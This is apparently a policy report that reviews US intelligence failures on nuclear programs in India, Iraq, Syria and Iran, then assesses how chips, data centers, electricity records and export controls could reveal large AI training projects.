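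An official review criticized the 1972 estimate for "waffling judgments" and concluded that it should have given 60–40 odds in favor of a decision to test. This seems a minor fault, because an even chance of a nuclear test was already a good reason to examine the photographs the government had. The review's more important findings were that Indian nuclear work was a low intelligence priority and that each group of analysts assumed another was looking for the hard evidence. Two years later, a follow-up study found that the review's recommendations had had little effect.

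The agencies did better in late 1995, when they detected preparations at India's test site. American diplomats protested, and India called off the test. Many observers credit the protest, but *U.S. Intelligence and India's Nuclear Tests* (Best 1998), a Congressional Research Service report, points out that the protest may also have shown India what American satellites could see.

In March 1998, the BJP, a Hindu nationalist party, took office in India after promising in its manifesto to "exercise the option to induct nuclear weapons". Indian leaders assured American officials that they were conducting a long policy review and would do nothing hasty. On April 13, CIA analysts suggested that a change in nuclear policy was not imminent. India conducted nuclear tests on May 11 and again two days later. It had kept the plan to a small circle and worked hard to hide its preparations from satellites.

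George Tenet, the CIA's director, said in *Press Statement by the Director of Central Intelligence George J. Tenet* (1998), "We did not get it right. Period." He asked David Jeremiah, a retired admiral, to review what had gone wrong. The full review is still secret, but Jeremiah described its findings to reporters. He thought both analysts and policymakers had assumed the BJP would behave like a Western party and drop its promise once it saw the economic cost. The agencies were also collecting more pictures than their staff could study, and only one analyst regularly watched for an Indian test.

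Jeremiah recommended consulting outside experts on a country when its politics changed, and having someone argue against the prevailing view. He said he personally didn't think better intelligence could have prevented the tests. Richelson finds the official explanations of the 1974 and 1998 failures "strikingly similar".

### Iraq before 1991 and in 2002

In the 1980s, American analysts knew that Iraq was buying centrifuge parts, but they did not know the full size of its nuclear program. When the Gulf War began in January 1991, the American target list included two nuclear sites, and inspectors later found more than 20.

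Much of what the agencies had missed was an Iraqi effort to enrich uranium with calutrons, machines that use large magnets to separate its different forms. The United States had used them in the Manhattan Project and then abandoned them as wasteful, and American analysts did not expect anyone to build them again. An Iraqi who reached American forces after the war described the machines. In June 1991, inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body that checks nuclear facilities, photographed trucks carrying calutrons away while Iraqi guards fired into the air. That September, inspectors seized documents showing that Iraq had also been designing a bomb.

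This discovery affected how analysts read later evidence. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998, and the agencies had few good sources there afterward. In October 2002 they issued a National Intelligence Estimate, their formal joint judgment. Most of the agencies concluded that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program and would probably have a weapon within the decade if nobody stopped it. Langan Riekhof and Lin list reasons for suspicion, including Saddam Hussein's past use of banned weapons, his record of deception and his obstruction of inspectors. After the invasion, American investigators found that the nuclear program had ended in 1991.

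The main physical evidence was a shipment of high-strength aluminum tubes, which the CIA believed were for centrifuges. The Energy Department, whose laboratories employed the government's centrifuge experts, thought they were probably for something else. Iraq was in fact using such tubes for artillery rockets. The State Department's intelligence bureau went further and found the evidence too weak to show that Iraq was rebuilding its program at all. The estimate recorded both objections, but they did not change its main conclusion.

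President George W. Bush appointed a commission to investigate, usually called the WMD (weapons of mass destruction) Commission. In 2005 it reported that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their prewar judgments about Iraqi weapons. The commissioners traced part of the problem to 1991, when analysts were shaken by how much they had missed. By 2002, analysts were in effect asking for proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they took missing evidence as a sign of concealment.

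Political pressure is harder to assess. According to the National Security Archive account of India, White House concerns encouraged, or some say compelled, analysts to pick out evidence of Iraqi weapons. The WMD Commission found no case in which pressure made analysts change a judgment, though it thought the atmosphere had discouraged doubt. Both could be true, because analysts who already share a government's assumption can confirm it without being told to.

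The IAEA's inspectors, who returned to Iraq in November 2002, came much closer to the truth. In March 2003, less than two weeks before the invasion, the agency's director, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the UN Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear program and that the tubes were probably not for centrifuges.

### Syria and Iran

On September 6, 2007, Israeli aircraft destroyed a building that housed a nuclear reactor near the Euphrates in eastern Syria. American officials later said they had worried for years about nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea, and had seen the building in satellite pictures but could not tell what it was. Syria had put walls and a roof around the reactor to disguise its shape. In the spring of 2007, Israel had given the United States photographs taken from the ground and inside the building, which showed a reactor much like North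 Korea's at Yongbyon.

American analysts then had high confidence that the building was a reactor but low confidence that Syria had a weapons program, because they had not found a reprocessing plant to separate the plutonium. President Bush cited this uncertainty when he refused Israel's request to bomb the site. In 2011, the IAEA concluded that the building was very likely a reactor.

An Iranian exile group publicly revealed Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz in August 2002, although American officials said they already knew about the site. Intelligence agencies had a clearer success with a second plant, inside a mountain at Fordow. By their own account, American, British and French intelligence had watched it for years before their leaders exposed it in September 2009, while Iran was still building it. The plant's size was evidence of its purpose, because it was designed for about 3,000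 centrifuges, too few to fuel a power station but enough to make material for roughly one bomb a year.

In 2005, the agencies had high confidence that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. In a 2007 estimate, they concluded with equally high confidence that it had halted its weapons program in the fall of 2003, though it was still enriching uranium. Critics suspected them of overcorrecting after Iraq. But the IAEA's final assessment in 2015 broadly supported the 2007 judgment, finding that Iran had run a coordinated effort before the end of 2003 and only scattered activities after that.

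### Why some things were easier to learn

US analysts could find nuclear facilities more easily than they could determine a government's intentions, but they could see a building for years without knowing what it was. They recognized the Syrian reactor about six years after construction began. Satellite images can show roads, fences and walls, but often not the equipment analysts need to see to identify a building's purpose.

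Intentions were harder to discover, in part because governments had not always decided what to do. In September 1972, a month after the American estimate, India's prime minister, Indira Gandhi, probably approved the final preparations for a test. Even a perfectly placed spy might have reported in August that she was undecided. Once a government has the materials and a design, a test may depend only on a decision by a few people, who can wait years to make it.

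Analysts often predicted the wrong date for a country's first nuclear weapon. They expected the Soviet and Chinese tests later than they happened because they misjudged the supply of uranium or plutonium. Their estimates for Iran were too early. In 1992 the CIA's director, Robert Gates, said that Iran could have a nuclear weapon by 2000, but it did not. The Soviet case also shows why a single date can mislead. Hillenkoetter's memorandum gave an early date and a likely one, and after the test, he and his critics each cited the date that suited their argument.

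Iraq is the only well-documented case in which one failure pushed analysts toward the opposite error. They overestimated Germany's program before they underestimated the Soviet Union's, but prewar geology and the American timetable explain the second error well enough. The 2007 revision on Iran seems to have been a correction rather than an overcorrection.

People on the ground often learned what satellites could not. Gomberg uncovered Dimona through conversations, and inspectors and an Iraqi informant revealed the calutrons. But people could also be wrong or lie. In 1972, the head of Canada's atomic energy agency assured American diplomats that there was "no chance" of an Indian test under the leaders at the time. An Iraqi exile code-named Curveball falsely claimed that Iraq had mobile biological weapons laboratories, and his claims became a main basis for the 2002 judgment on biological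 weapons. Inspectors did well in Iraq after 1991 because they had wide powers to enter buildings, interview scientists and take samples and documents. By contrast, the Americans who inspected Dimona in the 1960s went on visits that their Israeli hosts arranged.

### How far the record can be trusted

This record probably makes the agencies look worse than they were. Governments order inquiries after failures, and these produce documents that historians can later obtain. Successes may stay secret for decades. A warning that leads to successful diplomacy may also leave no visible event, as in India in 1995. The CIA had a source inside Taiwan's nuclear program, Colonel Chang Hsien-yi, who left for the United States in January 1988. Washington then forced Taiwan to shut the program down. Lists of intelligence surprises omit the case because Taiwan never had a bomb.

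Hindsight makes the failures look easier to avoid than they were. After the 1998 tests, Jeremiah's team had ten analysts study the evidence for about five days, and they could piece together signs that something might have been going on. But similar activity had been visible at the site for years, and the analysts at the time had to work out whether the last few days were different. The reports of an Indian test in early 1972 also look prophetic now, but an analyst who had used them to warn of a test that month would have been wrong by more than two years.

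Secrecy also hides parts of the failures. Censors removed the discussion of satellite photographs from the public version of the 1974 review, and the WMD Commission kept its findings on Iran and North Korea classified. Newly declassified documents can still change what is known. Burr and Cohen (2024), in *1960 Intelligence Report Said Israeli Nuclear Site Was for Weapons*, published a December 1960 report in which the government's atomic intelligence committee correctly stated that Dimona would include a plant for separating plutonium. Yet analysts treated the question as unsettled in every later report known to Burr and Cohen until the late 1960s.

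## How does warning of AI progress differ from warning of a weapons program?

Nuclear analysts made mistakes, but they had advantages that AI analysts lack. They knew what a bomb had to contain, which kinds of plant made the material, and what a test would look like. Researchers still often compare the two technologies. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Those works are about governance rather than intelligence, but many of the features they compare also matter for warning.

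| Feature | Nuclear bomb | AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Required materials | Plutonium or highly enriched uranium | Chips, electricity, data and methods, in unknown amounts |
| Physical traces | Reactors, enrichment plants, radioactive particles | Data centers, which look much the same whatever they compute |
| Who does the work | Governments | Mostly private companies |
| Civilian uses | Power and medicine, in specialized facilities | Almost any office work |
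| Finishing line | Enough material and a working design | No agreed threshold |
| Proof of success | A test explosion, though some countries skip it | No single equivalent |
| Ease of copying | Each bomb needs more material | A finished model is a file |
| Speed | Years to build the plants | New models every few months |
| Effect of possession | Rivals change their plans at once | Depends largely on how the owner uses it |

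### No agreed finishing line

After scientists discovered nuclear fission in 1938, physicists could see that a bomb was possible in theory and that the main obstacle was getting enough material to sustain an explosive chain reaction. The IAEA now treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium, as roughly enough for one bomb. An analyst who learns that a plant makes 5 kilograms of uranium-235 a month in this form can estimate that the plant needs five months to make enough for a bomb.

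Nobody can do this calculation for AGI. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026), an account of a paper by OpenAI, mentions economic modeling that assumes AGI would take 2,500 times as much computing as today's largest training runs. The real multiple might be ten or a million, or developers might already have enough computing and lack only a method.

The computing needed for a given ability also falls as methods improve. If better software cut it by two-thirds each year, a project that needs 90,000 chips today would need 30,000 next year and 10,000 the year after. A developer could therefore cross an important threshold without constructing any new buildings for satellites to detect. Hastings-Woodhouse also calls the relationship between training compute and performance unpredictable and notes that abilities can improve in sudden jumps.

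There may also be more routes to AGI than to a nuclear bomb, which needs either highly enriched uranium or plutonium. *China's Advanced AI Research* (Hannas, Chang and colleagues, 2022) lists five theoretical routes to broadly capable AI, including today's machine learning, reverse-engineering the human brain, and connecting brains to computers. Machine learning has since advanced so much further than the others that an agency should spend most of its effort monitoring it. But Hannas and colleagues acknowledge that their survey of Chinese laboratories might have missed a transformative development "hiding in plain sight".

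They also see no clear break between ordinary AI and AI that meets a given definition of "advanced". According to Third Way's *What Is the Artificial Intelligence Singularity*, the economist Tyler Cowen believes that OpenAI's o3 model, released in 2025, qualified as AGI. An agency that used Cowen's standard would have reported AGI in 2025, while one that used the Forecasting Research Institute's might still be waiting in 2050. Stokes makes this point when he writes that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable.

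### No test explosion

A nuclear test settles most arguments about whether a country can build a bomb. In 1949, air filters caught debris from a Soviet test, though some senior American officials still did not want to believe the evidence. In the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*, the defense analyst Iskander Rehman doubts that AI will have any equivalent of those filters. He expects people to take longer to recognize artificial superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in every field, especially if it does not resemble human intelligence.

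A nuclear test can send debris across a border, but a developer can test an AI model on its own computers without leaving such evidence. Outsiders who obtained the model would still have trouble proving what it could do. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) explains that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that trained experts can check against objective standards. Researchers who study the inner workings of AI models cannot yet offer evidence that all their colleagues would accept. Analysts can give a model tasks and score the results, but they would still have to agree on which scores matter.

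The contrast with nuclear weapons has limits, however. A country can acquire nuclear weapons without a known test, as Israel did. AI companies also sell access to their models, so a foreign analyst can often try one on the day it comes out. This puts AI analysts in a better position to judge released models than nuclear analysts were in to judge weapons, though secret models are probably harder to judge than secret weapons programs were.

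### Private companies and civilian products

The American and Soviet governments isolated the scientists who built their bombs. Most leading AI researchers work for companies that advertise for staff, publish some of their findings and compete for customers. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe assume that breakthroughs toward AGI will be fairly visible because companies have strong commercial reasons to publicize them. They add that a state could use this open commercial work as cover for military applications.

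Their assumption is reasonable while companies are competing for customers. It would fail if a government took over a laboratory, or if a company decided that its best model was worth more as a private research tool than as a product. Rehman warns that private control could also let crucial military technology develop without the US government's knowledge, which was hardly a danger with the Manhattan Project.

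Analysts tracking AI would also lack inspections, one of their best sources on nuclear programs, because AI's civilian and military uses are mixed. Vaynman and Volpe argue that governments could let inspectors into a nuclear power plant because the visit revealed little about their other forces. AI is used throughout both the economy and the military, so few governments would accept a proper inspection, which might expose trade secrets and weaknesses in weapons.

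Inspectors would also learn less from a data center than from a uranium enrichment plant. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that inspectors can measure how highly a plant has enriched its uranium, which helps them tell fuel for power stations from material for bombs. A data center contains no physical trace of which computations its chips have run. Its size is also weak evidence of its purpose, unlike the size of Iran's plant at Fordow.

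### Copying and speed

A spy who copies a finished AI model gets the product itself. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. By contrast, after Soviet spies stole information about the American bomb, the Soviet Union still had to mine uranium and build reactors. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) points out that released models spread cheaply without any theft.

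In 2025 Miles Brundage, who writes on AI policy, cited a RAND finding that leading AI companies were years away from reliably keeping out skilled state hackers. He therefore expects other countries to stay close behind the United States, limited mainly by the computing power they have to adapt and run the models they steal. An agency that saw no large training project in a country could not conclude that the country had no advanced model, since the country might have stolen one. The agency could be more confident that a country with few chips would be unable to run many copies.

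AI also advances faster than a weapons program. A government needs years to build an enrichment plant, which gives analysts time to correct their first impressions, but AI companies release new models every few months. As an illustration of how fast progress could become, OpenAI's paper imagines a century's worth of military science in every decade. At that rate, before the last submarine in a new class first deployed, science would have advanced beyond what planners expected by the end of the submarine's life. Even at today's pace, a formal estimate that takes the agencies six months to agree on could describe models that nobody uses anymore.

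### Whether possession is enough

According to Langan Riekhof and Lin, weapons of mass destruction matter strategically even if nobody uses them, because their existence forces rivals to change their plans and alliances. AGI might not have this effect. Rehman compares it with electricity and the internet, which took years or decades to spread through economies. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) argues that AGI could cause strategic surprise only if its owner built it into military capabilities and its applications were visible.

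The political scientist James Fearon, writing in the same collection as Brundage, thinks AGI is unlikely to let one country disarm a nuclear rival in a single strike. The attack would be extremely complex, the attacker could not rehearse it under real conditions, and the defender could use decoys or disconnect important systems from networks. If Fearon is right, the United States could learn of a foreign AGI some months late and still deter an invasion.

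Cyberattacks are a possible exception to this slow conversion of technology into power. The owner of a model that is very good at breaking into networks can use it without first building a factory or training an army. Dumbacher's condition that applications be visible also seems too strict here, because a hidden attack could do its damage before anyone knew what had caused it.

### Where the nuclear comparison holds

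The nuclear comparison works best for the early stages, when a developer is gathering what it needs. Leading-edge chips are scarce and come from a handful of manufacturers. Large data centers need grid connections, cooling equipment and a lot of money. Few researchers know how to train the strongest models, and their colleagues tend to notice when they change jobs or stop publishing. Analysts can track these inputs much as US analysts followed India's reactors, uranium and senior scientists.

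Several of the works in Hatz's review treat chips as the counterpart of uranium and plutonium. In one of them, Baker compares nuclear arms control with possible AI treaties and concludes that verifying an AI agreement might be no harder than verifying a nuclear one, provided governments concentrate on hardware and develop the methods in advance. Sarah Kreps is more skeptical. She calls nuclear systems "hardware-bound, visible, and countable" and contrasts them with computer code, which people can copy or conceal. But she still thinks tracking compute and energy use could help verify what a developer is doing.

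Chips are harder to trace than uranium because they give off no radiation, and governments have less practice counting them. SLDinfo notes that there are no established measures of "National Inference Compute" or "Compute Mobilization Latency" comparable to counts of nuclear stockpiles. The terms appear to mean the computing power a country has for running AI and the time it would need to redirect that power to a national purpose. Both seem worth measuring because they affect what a country could do with a model it had built or stolen.

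### Biological weapons, cyber capabilities and codebreaking

Biological weapons resemble AI in two ways that nuclear weapons do not. Much of the work looks like civilian research, and a stolen sample can grow into a large supply. Both traits make biological weapons hard to monitor. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) points out that nuclear facilities and materials give inspectors something physical to check, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no verification system. The Soviet Union signed that treaty in 1972 and then hid a huge weapons program partly inside civilian institutes. Western governments began to grasp its scale only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. But a small laboratory can grow a dangerous germ, while training a frontier model takes a very large data center, so the biological comparison makes AI development look easier to hide than it is.

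Dumbacher prefers to group AGI with information technologies such as computer networks and radio. A bystander cannot see them being used, and they have military effects only through equipment such as jets, pipelines or water plants. Her argument is mainly about arms control, where governments have agreed to far fewer limits on information technologies than on nuclear or chemical weapons, but it applies to warning too. An attacker can copy a cyber tool, test it in private and keep it hidden until it is used, as with Stuxnet, the malicious software that damaged Iranian centrifuges. The same is true of a finished AI model. But unlike most cyber tools, the model would still be useful after the victim repaired one flaw, because it could look for another. Another difference is that a small team can write a cyber tool without the construction that precedes a frontier model.

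A government hiding its AGI would most resemble one hiding its success at codebreaking. During the Second World War, Britain read messages that Germany had encrypted with its Enigma machines. Germany investigated suspicious losses and concluded more than once that the cipher was safe. Britain encouraged this conclusion by restricting who knew the secret and by sending reconnaissance planes to provide another explanation for what it had learned. A government could likewise use a secret AI to plan operations or design weapons and credit the results to human experts. Analysts might then have to infer the AI's existence from a rival's unusual run of success, which could also have ordinary causes. A company that needs paying customers has much less reason to hide its AI in this way.

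### Which nuclear practices carry over

Analysts can still map scarce inputs, as they do for nuclear programs, provided that they use the results to judge who could attempt a large project rather than to predict a date. They should also keep looking for people with inside knowledge, who revealed Israel's reactor and Iraq's calutrons when satellites could not. Such people are likely to matter even more in AI, because the decisive advance may be a method, which imagery cannot detect.

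Analysts should revise their estimates of a rival's supplies when the rival's results contradict them. In the Soviet case, analysts trusted their estimate of the Soviet uranium supply over the evidence from calcium shipments. US officials similarly put too much weight on China's chip shortage before DeepSeek released R1.

Other habits from tracking weapons programs would mislead AI analysts. They cannot wait for a test, infer a data center's purpose from its size, or assume that a country with no training project has no advanced model. They would need to watch for model theft and track how quickly a rival deploys its models. They would also need to revise their indicators after each major advance. An indicator based on AGI needing 90,000 chips, for example, would be dangerously out of date if 10,000 became enough.

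## Can chips, data centers and electricity reveal a large AI project?

Analysts can find most of the large data centers where developers train frontier models and estimate how much computing each could do, though any one of these estimates may be wrong by a factor of two or more. They usually cannot tell from outside what the computers are working on. A country's total computing capacity is harder to estimate, because its companies may rent chips abroad and smugglers may bring chips in.

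### From a building to a number of chips

Epoch AI, a research organization that maps AI data centers, has published a detailed account of its method in *Methodology*. Its researchers find sites through news, company announcements and satellite pictures. Three features together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment on the roof or around the walls, rows of backup generators, and a nearby electrical substation.

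Cooling equipment is the most useful of these for measurement, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, then use manufacturers' specifications to estimate how much heat the units can remove. This gives them the power of the computing equipment, which they divide by the power each chip needs to get the number of chips. At a Google site in Omaha, for example, Epoch AI counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each and estimated 210.5 megawatts of cooling, almost exactly the capacity stated in a permit.

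The method can also produce large errors when analysts misidentify cooling equipment. Epoch AI once mistook another kind of cooler at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers and estimated the building's power at 1.5 gigawatts, which was unrealistic for its size. It now expects 80 percent of its power estimates to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
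|---|---|---|
| Satellite pictures | Location, size, stage of construction, cooling and power equipment | Which chips are inside and who uses them |
| Thermal images | Whether the equipment is running | What it is computing |
| Power lines, substations and generators | Roughly how much electricity the site could use | How much it actually uses |
| Permits and procurement records | Planned capacity, generator sizes, often the owner | Whether the plans changed; many governments publish no permits |
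| Chip shipments and sales records | How many chips of each type a buyer received | Where the chips went next |

A large site's power connections are hard to miss. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) notes that even public satellite pictures show the transmission lines to aluminum smelters and desalination plants, which need comparable amounts of power. Spending is another clue. Epoch AI estimates that a data center typically costs about $30 billion per gigawatt, so a 150-megawatt site would cost around $4.5 billion.

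Anyone watching Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, had about 20 months' notice before its first AI building was running, which is near the upper end of the usual window for strategic warning. According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, workers began clearing the land in October 2023, and the building was running by June 2025. The researchers inferred that it was running from its finished structure and from traces of moving fans in the pictures. In March 2026, they saw water vapor above that building's cooling towers, but they did not yet count another building as fully operational because a crane still stood over it. By August, they estimated that the campus had 170 megawatts of computing equipment.

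They could not see the chips, so they inferred from company disclosures and from which chips were available at the time that Huawei had installed its own Ascend chips. To compare different chips, Epoch AI converts them into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match their peak speed. Horinger's estimated total is about 81,000, or 480 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* puts that site at 199,000 on 237 megawatts, or 840 per megawatt. An analyst who assumed that Horinger used Google's mix of chips would overstate its computing capacity by about three-quarters.

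### A worked example

As an illustration, suppose a site draws 150 megawatts. If each chip, with its share of the servers and cooling, needs 1.4 kilowatts, the site holds about 107,000 chips. Suppose each can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of an H100 in the 16-bit arithmetic common in AI. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so assume that the developer gets 40 percent of this speed. In 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, the site would perform:

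107,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8,640,000 ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations

Other reasonable assumptions give quite different answers for the same building:

| Operations per second per chip | At 20 percent use | At 40 percent use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 × 10¹⁵ (a slower chip) | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ |
| 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10²⁶ | 3.7 × 10²⁶ |
| 2 × 10¹⁵ (a newer chip) | 3.7 × 10²⁶ | 7.4 × 10²⁶ |

The highest figure is eight times the lowest. Training the trillion-parameter model in the earlier example takes about 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so in 100 days the site could train six such models or fail to finish one.

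The table also leaves out some sources of error. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, estimates that an H100 needs about 1.6 kilowatts including cooling, which would reduce the count to 94,000 chips. An H100 is also about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which many developers now use for training. The 100 days are a guess, since people outside the company may not know when a training run began.

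An analyst should therefore report a range and say which assumption affects it most. Even a wide range can rule out some sites. For example, a site one-hundredth as large could not train that model in 100 days under any of the assumptions in the table.

### Training models or serving customers

A data center looks much the same whatever it computes, so the 3.7 × 10²⁶ operations could be one large training run, thousands of small experiments or 100 days of chatbot traffic. A company may also move chips between uses as demand changes. Epoch AI often does not know which company is using a site, because AI developers rent computing under private agreements.

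Electricity use could help reveal that a site is training AI. During training, thousands of chips usually calculate together and then exchange results together, so the site's power use tends to rise and fall in a regular rhythm. Power use is less regular when the chips are serving customers, whose requests arrive at irregular times. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) describes a detector that looks for the training rhythm in readings from a power meter at the site. In tests on simulated readings, it could distinguish training from customer use. Using it on a foreign project would require detailed readings from the site, which a foreign government is unlikely to hand over.

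Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, are cautious about such methods when the operator is a government that wants to deceive. Earlier researchers had some success identifying what chips were doing, but nobody was trying to fool them. Scher and Thiergart rate a more intrusive version as highly feasible within two years. Inspectors would get temporary access to the code, record what permitted work looks like, and check later activity against those records. This might suit a treaty, but an intelligence agency tracking an unwilling rival would need other evidence of a site's purpose, such as an intercepted message or an employee's account.

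### Finding undeclared data centers

Most research on finding hidden data centers is about verifying possible treaties. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) divide the problem into checking what a country does with the chips it declares and making sure that it has no others. They list six main methods, ranging from security features in the chips to interviews with staff, and treat satellite images only as a supplement. One of the six is national intelligence work, which they say a country may be able to do without anyone's permission, but they call its effectiveness unclear.

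How easily analysts can find a data center depends on its size. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) assessed data centers of several sizes, assuming at first that nobody was trying to hide them.

| Size in H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Prospects of finding it |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 or more | 10 megawatts or more | Mostly detectable, chiefly by satellite |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Difficult, because hospitals and hotels use similar cooling equipment |
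| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | Very poor, because nothing outside looks distinctive |

The 10-megawatt limit is uncertain because it comes from one open study. A program that examined satellite pictures found every data center above that size in the study's sample and missed the four below it. Intelligence agencies have better pictures and other sources, so they may be able to find smaller sites. Deliberate concealment would make sites harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they cannot rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000.

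At the speed and use assumed in the worked example, even a site at the lower end of that range, with 10,000 chips, could train the trillion-parameter model in about a year. Analysts could therefore miss a slow project more easily than a fast one, which would need more chips at once.

Electricity records could reveal much smaller sites, at least within a government's own country. Parshall calculates that 16 H100 chips with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households, while most businesses use far less power at night. BC Hydro has already found hidden loads of this size in British Columbia, where cannabis growers were stealing electricity at about 4,000 sites, each using an estimated 20 to 40 kilowatts. By comparing the power entering parts of its network with the power its customers' meters recorded, the company eventually cut the theft by more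 than 80 percent.

If an operator has disguised its electricity use, inspectors would have to visit buildings. Suppose a project has spread its chips over 130 of the roughly 235,000 American sites that Parshall considers possible hosts. A random visit would have about a 1 in 1,800 chance of finding one of them. But inspectors need to find just one site to learn that the project exists, and about 5,400 visits would give them a 95 percent chance of doing so. Over two years, that is 2,700 visits a year, less than a tenth of the number US workplace safety inspectors make.

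These results assume that the government can obtain trustworthy electricity records and enter private buildings. American officials might be able to do both in the United States, given the legal authority, but they could do neither in China without China's agreement. The research is therefore more encouraging for enforcing a treaty than for secretly monitoring a rival.

### Counting a country's chips

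Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory rather than rely on finding data centers. Fewer than 20 plants make advanced AI chips, and when they wrote, more than 80 percent of data-center power went to computing other than AI. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose an international registry of chip plants, AI chips and data centers, with national intelligence agencies looking for violations. They accept that small quantities of chips would escape the registry but doubt these would be enough to build the most powerful models.

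Even without such a registry, researchers can account for a large share of the world's AI chips. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and the remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. That would be enough to fill the 150-megawatt site in the worked example nine times over.

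A national count of AI chips has to combine imports with domestic production. *Geopolitics of AI* describes an Epoch AI database that does this with customs and manufacturing data. China's domestic production is still small. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia has 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a scarce component of AI chips, as Huawei in 2026. The gap should narrow to 11 times by 2028. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's. If these estimates are right, a mistake about Huawei's factories would distort the count less than a mistake about how many foreign chips Chinese companies can use.

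The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) explains that the controls assume officials can detect when a buyer diverts chips through a third country, but give them no way to do so. *5G CATS* (2026), a proposal for chips that need authorization over a mobile network, describes several recent cases. In August 2025, federal prosecutors charged two people in California with shipping Nvidia chips to China through Singapore and Malaysia for almost three years. In October 2026, US authorities arrested the owner of a California server business on an indictment alleging that more than $300 million of servers had gone to China by similar routes. One estimate is that $1 billion of Nvidia chips reached restricted destinations in three months of 2025. If each chip and its share of a server cost $40,000, that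 would be 25,000 chips, nearly a quarter of the number at the site in the worked example.

In each case, investigators reconstructed the route from shipping and payment records months or years later. Such evidence can correct an old estimate but would come too late to warn of a project already using the chips.

Chips that report their own location might shorten the delay. Scher and Thiergart explain that servers in known places would send a chip a message and time its reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from within 1,500 kilometers. But someone who extracted the secret key that the chip uses to prove its identity could send false replies from elsewhere. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) cites reports that Nvidia had built location-checking technology by December 2025 and that a House committee approved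 a Chip Security Act in March 2026. Neither would help much with the millions of chips already sold unless their owners could add the feature.

Chinese companies can also rent advanced chips in other countries, legally or illegally. If a Singaporean company rents its data center in Malaysia to a Chinese AI developer, a count of chips located in China or owned by Chinese companies would omit those chips. Only a count of the chips Chinese companies use would include them. That count matters most for judging what a Chinese developer could train, but it is the hardest to make because the rental agreements are private. Rented chips would be less useful for a secret government project, since the owner could notice unusual activity or cut off access.

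In November 2026, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricted this practice. BIS (2026) said it aimed to stop companies from using data centers in third countries to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on November 19, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's analysis, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It requires a license for advanced chips used in data centers that provide "significant" computing to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under US arms embargoes. Because of the risk of smuggling, the rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand. Purchases by qualifying American-owned companies there are exempt, but the exporter must report them.

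The rule could make a national count easier, because license applications and exporters' reports should give officials better records of who has the chips. It could also make a count harder, because customers who expect a refusal may rent through intermediaries, and analysts could then mistake a decline in visible rentals for a decline in Chinese computing. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* calls for requiring computing providers to identify their customers. Intermediaries could still lie, but officials would have a record to check.

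### Why computing power is becoming a weaker indicator

Even an accurate count of chips becomes a weaker guide each year to what their owner can build, because better methods reduce the computing needed. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that this requirement falls by about two-thirds a year. The work chips do per watt also grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At these rates, a training run that needs 150 megawatts today would, in less than two years, need less than 10 megawatts, the limit for reliable detection by satellite.

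Computing power is a reasonable indicator of who could reach AGI first, because developers with the largest data centers can also use better methods to build still stronger models. It is a much poorer indicator of who could repeat the achievement a few years later.

AI methods often come from experiments too small to detect. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites a study of the innovations behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, two leading models of 2024. Researchers had developed about half of these innovations with less computing power than eight H100 chips provide. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so a developer would usually need more chips to learn whether a method was worth using in a frontier model.

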